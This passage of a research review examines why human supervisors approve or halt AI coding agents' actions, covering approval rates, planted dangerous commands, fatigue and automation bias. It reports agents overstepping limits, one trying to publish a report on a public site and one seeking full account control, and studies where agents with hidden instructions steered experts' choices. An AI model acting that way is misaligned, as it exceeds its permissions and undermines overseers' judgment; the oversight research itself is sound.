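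People reward both doctors and supervisors of AI agents for visible effort, partly because they rarely learn what would have happened without it. Hofmann describes patients who believe that unnecessary treatment saved them. Their gratitude encourages the doctor to do the same again. Similarly, a supervisor who halts an agent's sound plan and the supervisor's manager may both believe that halting it prevented an accident, since the plan never ran. Awanzo and Thompson list a lack of unbiased feedback among the causes of poor decisions in critical care. Supervisors also lack this feedback if they never see what the actions they stopped would have done.

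Other pressures on doctors to act are weaker for supervisors of AI agents. A supervisor seldom faces somebody in pain who is asking for help, although a client whose website is down can be nearly as insistent. Deleting leftover files is also less urgent than treating some patients. Supervisors don't normally earn a fee for each action they approve, or need to approve deletions to keep up their skills. If a company did pay reviewers by the number of requests they cleared, the payment scheme would be a likelier explanation for fast approvals than action bias.

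Supervisors who use an agent for their own work are more like patients than doctors, and nobody will sue them for waiting, so the experiments on cancer treatment and antibiotics are a better guide to their behavior than the surveys of doctors. In those experiments, some people chose an action that would harm them even though nobody was pressing them to act. The share who did so ranged from about 10% for antibiotics to 65% for surgery, so the medical evidence gives no single rate to expect among supervisors.

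## Approving single actions: what usage data and experiments show

Most of the evidence about supervisors of AI agents comes from programmers, who may answer dozens of permission prompts in a day. Researchers have measured how often programmers approve actions and what they miss, and have asked them why. None of these studies isolates action bias, mainly because none compares what happened after people approved with what would have happened if they had waited.

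### How often users approve

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%, so the share refused had more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing. The two figures may also have been calculated differently.

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and some of these rules allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all prompts. The people who bypass prompts in these ways would probably have approved nearly everything, so the approval rate might be even higher if everyone saw every prompt.

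A high approval rate can occur without human weaknesses such as fatigue or time pressure. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the requests it checks, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether people approve too much, researchers need to test them on requests where the right answer is already known.

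### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic created such requests for an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested the automated check behind auto mode on the same commands.

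The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the check caught 937 (89%).

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the check together would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% is hard to apply to ordinary users, who could do better or worse than the testers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. A tester who assumed the company wouldn't let them wreck anything had an approval threshold close to zero, and could sensibly approve every prompt to finish the session. But people who know they're being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

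Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the result could mean that about one tester in seven was reliably careful, or that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the danger. The two explanations would call for different remedies, since an employer could select careful reviewers only if some people are reliably better than others.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary, safe prompts, so their sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are unknown. If they refused 3% of safe prompts, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5. If they refused only 0.1% of safe prompts, d′ would be about 2.0 and c about 2.1. The same catch rate could therefore come from testers who barely recognise danger or from testers who recognise it fairly well but refuse only when almost certain.

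The share of commands that testers caught fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline is the main experimental evidence for approval fatigue, but it explains few of the misses. If testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and those 36 extra catches are only 4% of the 910 commands they approved. Fatigue could account for more of the misses if testers brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their jobs, but the decline doesn't show whether they did.

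Each tester saw the dangerous command only once, so the decline also comes from comparing different people. Testers who read slowly may never have reached fifty prompts, and those who did may have been quick approvers from the start. If so, part of the decline reflects which testers remained rather than a change in their behavior.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the testers, these users were doing their own work, but they had also chosen how to supervise it. Those who approve by hand may do different work from those who use auto mode, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm their approvals caused.

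### A game in which threats are common

A timed browser game provides evidence about the opposite mistake, refusing safe actions. Players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands in a game that lasts 60 seconds, according to The HN Arcade's *Issue #11* (2026). Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested on spotting them.

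The average player missed one threat in three. The table shows miss rates for four categories of threat and refusal rates for three safe commands that players often blocked.

| Request | Right answer | Players who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the computer | Refuse | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as planting a task that runs on a schedule | Refuse | 23.8% |
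| Sending data to unknown services or running untrusted code | Refuse | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the job, such as reading stored passwords for online services | Refuse | 35.0% |
| Stopping a program to free the network port it is using | Approve | 43% |
| Deleting old build files before making new ones | Approve | 45% |
| Switching to the company's own source of software packages | Approve | 59% |

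Players seem to have judged many commands by how they looked. They were good at refusing a command to delete the whole disk, but nearly half refused a similar-looking command that deletes only files a programmer can recreate. 64.7% approved `npm run analyze`, which looks like routine analysis but in the game sent data to an outside server. The script's contents were visible in the history just above the prompt, so players who missed what it did had either not read the history or not understood it.

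About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt. A general urge to approve might explain that 7%, but not why so many players refused harmless housekeeping commands.

Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. Wauters sees the rise as a possible sign of fatigue but also suggests that players hurried as time ran out. Hurrying seems more likely in a game that lasts a minute. It might also explain the testers' decline, because people may speed up near the end of a paid session to get it finished. If the testers are tired, a break should help, and if they are hurrying, telling them that the session will soon end should worsen the decline.

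### When danger is rare

Players caught about 66% of threats and the testers caught 13.6%. Threats made up a third of the game's commands, whereas each tester saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones. People miss more of what they search for when it is rare, so the difference in catch rates doesn't show that the testers were worse at recognising danger.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched pictures for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. When targets were rare rather than present about half the time, people's criterion shifted 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell whether a target was present, changed by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Small studies tended to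 find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The shift was also larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right, and supervisors of agents often don't get this feedback.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people labelling images for AI systems. As targets became more common, the labellers missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

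Such a shift can be sensible. The best criterion, given earlier as ln(R · G / L) / d′, depends on R, the number of safe actions for each unsafe one. R was about 2 in the game. Suppose it was 50 for the testers, and that the two kinds of mistake mattered equally in both settings. For someone with a d′ of 2, the best criterion would then be about 1.6 standard deviations more lenient in the experiment than in the game. A player who caught 66% of threats would catch only about 11% after that shift, close to the testers' 13.6%.

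But the dangerous commands in the experiment were meant to be obvious, so it may be fairer to start from the 88% of plainly destructive commands that players caught. The same shift would reduce this to about 33%, which leaves much of the gap unexplained. The calculation also assumes that the testers knew how rare danger was, though nobody had told them. Still, it shows that ordinary reasoning about probabilities can lead people to approve more when danger is rare, even if they have no preference for acting.

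### What practitioners say about their approvals

Records of clicks don't show people's motives, but researchers can ask about them in interviews and surveys. In an October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default.

Many also said they were more careful when the stakes were higher. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of access. This roughly fits the approval threshold, since reading a harmless file can do little damage. These people may still approve too much, but they don't report approving every kind of request equally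 readily.

The 18 interviewees gave several reasons for approving without much thought. One said there were too many requests to go through, and another found reading each one exhausting. A third thought that checking defeated the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others, including the interviewee mentioned earlier who approved requests in a rush, described pressure to deliver. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they wouldn't read anything the agent produced, only test it afterwards.

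The complaints about the number of requests suggest fatigue, while the rush to finish is the closest this evidence comes to showing action bias. But approving quickly can be right when a deadline makes waiting harmful, and the interviews don't include enough detail about particular requests to tell whether it was. Salerno and colleagues conclude more narrowly that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, so software shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

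Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or to outside tools.

General carelessness doesn't seem to be why developers approve agents' actions without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Ignorance of the risks doesn't explain it either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and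 colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment needed because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data, without close review. This may be because the comparisons give people something concrete to check, or because people who like to check things tend both to inspect comparisons and to review actions closely. The survey did not cover whether the actions turned out to be safe, so approvals given without close review were not necessarily wrong.

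In a related task, reviewing code that agents propose to add to public projects, people approved more often as the months passed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. Approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on the code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. The proposed changes stayed about the same size. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

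Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more should have approved more without inspecting less. That argument isn't decisive, because someone with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to spend less time checking it, and the study didn't directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. If reviewers had increasingly wanted to get each decision over with, that time should have fallen, although most of it was probably spent in a queue.

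### Why people switch the prompts off

Some users turn off approval prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, a setting programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, a prompt had appeared but didn't make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

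Zhong and colleagues attribute the 80 cases to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session, which they compare to decision fatigue. People who switch prompts off accept the risk because they find the prompts worse. This may be reasonable for someone who would have approved nearly everything anyway, since the prompts would have taken time and prevented little harm.

Not every case fits that account. One user of Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning off the protection looks more like impatience to finish than tiredness. It would be action bias only if leaving the duplicates alone, or deleting them by hand, had a better expected result.

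The reports can't show how risky it is to switch prompts off, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. If more than 80 in 290 ordinary sessions ran without prompts, the reports would be consistent with such sessions being safer than average. The reports are more useful for showing how harm happens. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A user who approves it may lack the information to refuse, rather than have a preference for acting.

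Users who switch prompts off may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have decided that watching the work was a better use of their attention than answering prompts.

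### Testing the explanations

Approval fatigue fits the testers' decline and the interviewees' complaints, but it doesn't explain most of the early misses. Difficulty recognising danger fits the game results, since players let disguised threats through far more often than plain ones. It is a less convincing explanation for the testers' results, because the dangerous commands they reviewed were supposed to be easy to recognise. The rarity of those commands helps explain why the testers did worse than the players, but probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

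Automation bias is harder to assess because a permission prompt always comes from an agent proposing to act. Mitchell and colleagues also mention anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Either could produce high approval rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues report that people supervising a simulated day of an agent's work explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. To measure automation bias, researchers would have to vary the agent's advice while keeping the action the same.

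Action bias could also explain the testers' early misses, the players who approved everything and the interviewees who rushed, but each of these has at least one other plausible explanation. Testers and players could hold back only by refusing, not by postponing a decision until they had more information, so their choices don't show whether they would have acted even when waiting was the better option.

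Wanting to finish the task also leads supervisors to approve actions when the agent asks first. Only changing the default, so that the agent acts unless stopped, would distinguish this motive from action bias. None of the studies described so far in this section can separate the two, because each either used permission prompts or mixed several arrangements together.

### An experiment that would isolate action bias

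An experiment could separate the two motives by having the same people supervise under two defaults, with a real option to wait. Participants would supervise an agent that asks to delete files. For half the session, the agent would ask first and do nothing without an answer, and for the other half it would act after a short countdown unless the participant stopped it. Half the participants would start with each default.

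Suppose participants earn 10 cents for approving a sound deletion and lose a dollar for approving an unsound one. They can also pay 2 cents to wait for the files' owner, who always knows whether a deletion is sound. The experimenter tells them the chance that each deletion is sound, so differences in how well they recognise danger don't matter. The table gives the average result in cents.

| Chance that the deletion is sound | Delete at once | Wait for the owner | Never delete |
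|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.0 | +7.0 | 0 |
| 99% | +8.9 | +7.9 | 0 |

Waiting is best at 90%, so approving at once is a mistake. At 99%, it is best to delete at once, so halting the countdown is a mistake, even if the supervisor only wants to ask the owner. Action bias should lead a supervisor to make both mistakes.

For some of the 90% requests, the agent would instead recommend waiting for the owner, and it would wait unless the participant told it to go ahead. This would separate participants who follow the agent's advice from those who want it to act.

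| Explanation | Agent asks first, waiting is best | Agent acts unless stopped, going ahead is best | Agent recommends waiting, and waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action bias | Approves at once | Halts the deletion | Overrules the agent |
| Wish to finish the task | Approves at once | Lets it run | Overrules the agent |
| Automation bias | Approves if the agent advises it | Lets it run | Waits |
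| Approval fatigue | Approves at once, mostly late in the session | Lets it run | Waits |
| Omission bias | Waits or refuses | Lets it run | Waits |

Some participants might overrule the agent because they distrust it. To detect this, experimenters should have the agent sometimes recommend waiting when the chance is 99%, where overruling it is correct. A break halfway through would help to identify fatigue, and hiding the number of remaining requests from half the participants would show whether people hurry towards the end. Participants should also have other work to do during the countdowns, so that boredom isn't mistaken for action bias.

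Giving participants the probabilities makes the results easier to interpret, but supervisors don't ordinarily have them. A second stage could use real commands and ask participants to estimate how likely each is to be sound before they decide whether to approve it. As with the investors' forecasts, these estimates would distinguish people whose threshold for approval is too low from people who misjudged the command. Dangerous commands should be equally rare under both defaults, because a change in how often they appear would itself shift people's thresholds.

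Participants could supervise work on their own projects, which the testers did not do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. A similar system could let participants believe that a deletion mattered while the experimenter kept the originals safe. Participants would need to agree in advance to a study that might mislead them and learn the truth afterwards.

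The experiment would need more people than some existing studies have used. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a useful model because its volunteers judged both unsafe and legitimate requests. However, it divided its 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all, into groups of only 20. An experiment with separate groups would need about 290 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistakes from 20% to 30%. Testing the same people under both defaults would usually reduce that number.

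Each participant would also need to work under both defaults. Suppose half the participants want tasks finished and approve too soon, while the other half are cautious and halt too many deletions. The averages would show too many approvals under one default and too many halts under the other, as action bias predicts, even though no participant made both mistakes.

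## How an AI's proposed plan changes the supervisor's choice

A plan usually comes with reasons for going ahead, unlike most permission prompts. Suppose a company's website has become slow. An agent proposes to clear out old data, move the site to a larger server and restart it, and explains how each step should help. The supervisor may never have thought of moving the site, but now has to decide whether to stop the move.

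A plan like this could favour action in several ways. Going ahead becomes the reference point, so leaving the site where it is starts to feel like a departure. The plan gives reasons for going ahead but often leaves out the option of waiting, even though the site might recover by itself when tonight's sale ends. The supervisor must then think of waiting and find arguments for it without help, so refusing looks like the choice that needs defending.

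Experiments provide good evidence that people adopt an agent's reasons. The evidence on reference points and missing alternatives is indirect, and there is hardly any evidence on whether refusal feels harder to defend.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that people who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each used Claude Code to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service, then recommended whether to extend the service to all farms or close it.

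The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only enrolled farms |
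| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

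On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have agreed with a coin flip half the time, so a better measure of the agent's influence is how much it changed their choices. Analysts chose an option about 14% of the time when the agent leaned toward the alternative and about 86% of the time when it leaned toward that option, so the agent's lean raised the chance by 72 percentage points.

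Many analysts probably had no opinion before the agent gave its own. In about three-quarters of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked for alternatives. The agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a position. They switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

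The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain, at 17 points (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on it, too little to tell a modest effect from none. The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each analyst's recommendation using only which way the agent leaned on the four earlier decisions. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

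This makes sense because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, and the estimate could fall above or below that, depending on the measure chosen. Similarly, a supervisor reviewing a plan to tidy a computer might accept an early step that defines "leftover files" as anything nobody has opened for a year. That would settle much of what the agent will delete before any question about deletion comes up.

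Afterwards, most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A supervisor's written reasons for approving a plan are therefore poor evidence that they judged it independently. Repeating an argument isn't a sign of error, though, since the analyst may have found it convincing.

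The trial measures deference to a proposal, not action bias, because none of the decisions was between acting and waiting. Even the recommendation was a choice between expanding the service and closing it, with no option to run it unchanged for another season while collecting more data. Both options in every decision were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake.

Following the agent's suggestion may have been sensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who had watched the agent write sound code had some reason to trust its other suggestions, though writing sound code doesn't make it a good judge of whether yield per hectare is the right measure.

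The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. People supervising work they know well might follow an agent less, though neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence in the trial. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

The trial could also measure action bias if the coin flip decided whether the agent recommends acting or waiting, much as in the experiment proposed earlier. Suppose waiting is best, and 90% of people follow the agent when it recommends acting, but only 70% do when it recommends waiting. The share who act is then 30% when the agent recommends waiting and 90% when it recommends acting, which shows deference. But deference alone should make people follow both kinds of advice equally often, so the 20-point gap between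 90% and 70% would be a sign of action bias.

### Reasons, alternatives and refusal

Anchoring, the influence of whatever people see first, can affect experts without their noticing. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents anchored on these prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. This resembles what the analysts said about their own choices. However, the experiment tested prices, not plans, and doesn't show that proposing an action makes waiting feel like a departure from the plan. The study of failing projects mentioned earlier comes closer, since merely defining either continuing or stopping as the action made people more inclined to choose it.

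There is stronger evidence that the reasons an AI gives change people's choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most people still called them helpful.

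In the emotional scenarios, one of the worse options was to avoid the problem, so persuasive reasons can also favour inaction. A plan favours acting only because it gives reasons to act.

In the coin-flip trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. Because this was true for every analyst, the trial can't show how much a fair account of the alternative would have changed their choices. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gives some reason to think that such details matter. It tested 3,793 British and American adults on four scenarios designed to trigger known biases, including anchoring and reluctance to abandon sunk costs. AI advice could reduce the biases, but how well it worked depended on the bias and on how the AI presented its advice. Researchers could test whether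 presentation also affects supervisors' willingness to wait by adding a line such as "or leave the site alone until tomorrow" to half of an agent's plans.

The idea that refusal needs defending has the least support. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their original view. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many thought an AI couldn't really change its mind, so they saw little point in arguing.

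A supervisor who never states an objection may likewise end up without one. But a supervisor can refuse an agent's plan without giving a reason, which would be awkward with a colleague. Agents also revise their plans when users object, so people who work with them daily may learn that objecting is worthwhile.

### Why users refuse more plans than single actions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. This seems to contradict the idea that a written plan makes going ahead feel automatic, since users would then reject plans less often than single actions.

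Part of the gap may arise because a plan contains many steps, and an objection to any one of them can be enough to reject it. A user with an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. The rejection rate is compatible with the coin-flip trial for the same reason. Analysts went against the agent on 14% of analytical decisions, so a plan with four such decisions would contain at least one disagreement about 45% of the time. These figures are rough because real objections are not independent, but they show that someone can reject many plans while accepting most of what an agent proposes.

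Users also see far fewer plans than permission prompts. A plan normally comes before the work begins, while prompts interrupt the work repeatedly, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem with plans.

More is at stake in a plan, too, because a poor one can waste an hour of work, and this raises the approval threshold. Users may also be better at judging plans than individual commands, because they know what they want from a project even if they can't tell what a particular command will do. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says users tend to most want to exercise judgment on the overall strategy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most of those about how to do it.

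Users can also reject a plan in order to change it. A user who wants a different database or an extra feature may turn down the first version to get a better one. Suppose users reject 39 out of 100 plans but later approve revised versions of 33 of those. Only 6 plans then end with the agent doing nothing. Some revisions might make the plan more ambitious, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that users are reluctant to let the agent act.

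These explanations lead to different predictions. If users reject plans mainly to edit them, rejections should fall sharply once users can change a step without rejecting the rest. If fatigue explains the gap, users should reject fewer of the plans that arrive after forty permission prompts. To learn whether plans lead to too much action, a researcher would also have to record what the agent finally did and whether doing nothing would have been better.

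### Wrong advice in cockpits and clinics

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to perform a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. These people made what the researchers called errors of omission, missing events that the computer failed to report, and errors of commission, following its recommendations when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

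These terms are easy to confuse with omission bias and commission bias. An error of commission in this sense means following bad advice, which doesn't imply a preference for acting. For example, a doctor who sends a sick patient home because a computer wrongly recommends it has made an error of commission, even though the computer recommended doing nothing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors chose the right leading diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

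That average includes three cases with sound suggestions. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the cases where they appeared. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors consulted it, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

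An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience helps but doesn't remove the problem. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
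|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced doctors were better at resisting false AI warnings in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The AI wrongly flagged some scans as showing an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable either way, though the study had only nine readers in all. Because the AI's mistakes in the study were false alarms, it can't show whether readers would have believed a false all-clear as readily.

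Showing a supervisor the AI's reasoning may not make a bad plan much easier to spot. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading answers from a language model hindered doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so the size of the effect is unknown.

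Errors of omission are harder to study, because the doctor has no advice to accept or reject. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the lack of an AI warning as a sign that the patient is safe. Some of that trust is justified. If an AI were as accurate as the test in the earlier example, which caught 9 of the 10 sick patients in 1,000, only about 1 in 940 unflagged patients would have the disease. The doctor errs by not looking at the scan, or by ignoring a warning sign that is plainly visible on it.

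In a 2026 study of bowel images, *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers with an AI recorded only lesions that it had flagged. They seem to have relied on it completely, and they missed only 18 of 1,550 lesions, compared with 211 without it. But in a study of 50 mammogram readers described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

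People sometimes defer less to an AI than to another person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from an AI rather than a person. The readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct warnings. A supervisor who distrusts agents could likewise refuse a sound plan.

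Doctors in these studies mostly diagnose patients, while supervisors of agents decide what should happen next. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) examines a task closer to supervision. Twenty professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and check the agent's work. The wish to get things done may explain some of this, but so may a lack of the knowledge needed to check the agent's work.

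### Which way the AI leans

If supervisors follow an agent's proposals, the agent's own bias toward acting or not acting matters as much as theirs. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared AI models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models usually endorsed inaction, and their omission bias was stronger than people's. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so they could give opposite advice when the same question was phrased in reverse. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that prepares them to be chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

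An agent with a job to finish may behave quite differently from a chatbot answering a question about ethics. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. It would clearly have been better to tell the user that the upload had failed and ask what to do. In another case, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full control of the account. The user did want something done, but the agent went too far. An automated check blocked both attempts.

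Two incidents can't show how often agents do this. Anthropic also reports that the same check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that makes payroll software. But if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in the test described earlier, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. The Gusto figure could therefore come entirely from false alarms.

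There is better evidence that models are poor at deciding when to ask for help. Pathak and Krishna's robot experiment found that how often models asked did not vary with the burden of asking. Such a model will sometimes act without asking when it needs help and sometimes ask unnecessarily, so the result doesn't establish a general bias towards acting.

The lean may also depend on the subject. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers but varied what the numbers described. In all three areas tested, agents reached a positive conclusion most often when it matched what the model already believed, and least often when it did not. An agent that believes larger servers usually fix slow websites might therefore read ambiguous data as a reason to move the site.

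A supervisor who tends to follow the agent's recommendation could approve action too often even without an action bias. Suppose acting is right in 60% of cases but the agent recommends it in 90%. If the supervisor simply follows the agent in 72% of cases and judges the other 28% correctly, they will approve action in about 82% of cases (0.72 × 90% + 0.28 × 60%). The 72% would match the coin-flip trial if the remaining choices in that trial were unrelated to the agent's recommendation. The true approval rate would probably be lower, because people should find it easier to disagree when one option is clearly wrong.

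Adding a second supervisor might not help much if both use the same agent. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran their agent without assigning it a lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so two supervisors would usually get the same plan, supported by the same arguments.

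## When supervisors step in without need

Action bias can also lead a supervisor to interrupt, edit or override work that was going well. The harm is easy to calculate in one simple case.

### Correcting random errors

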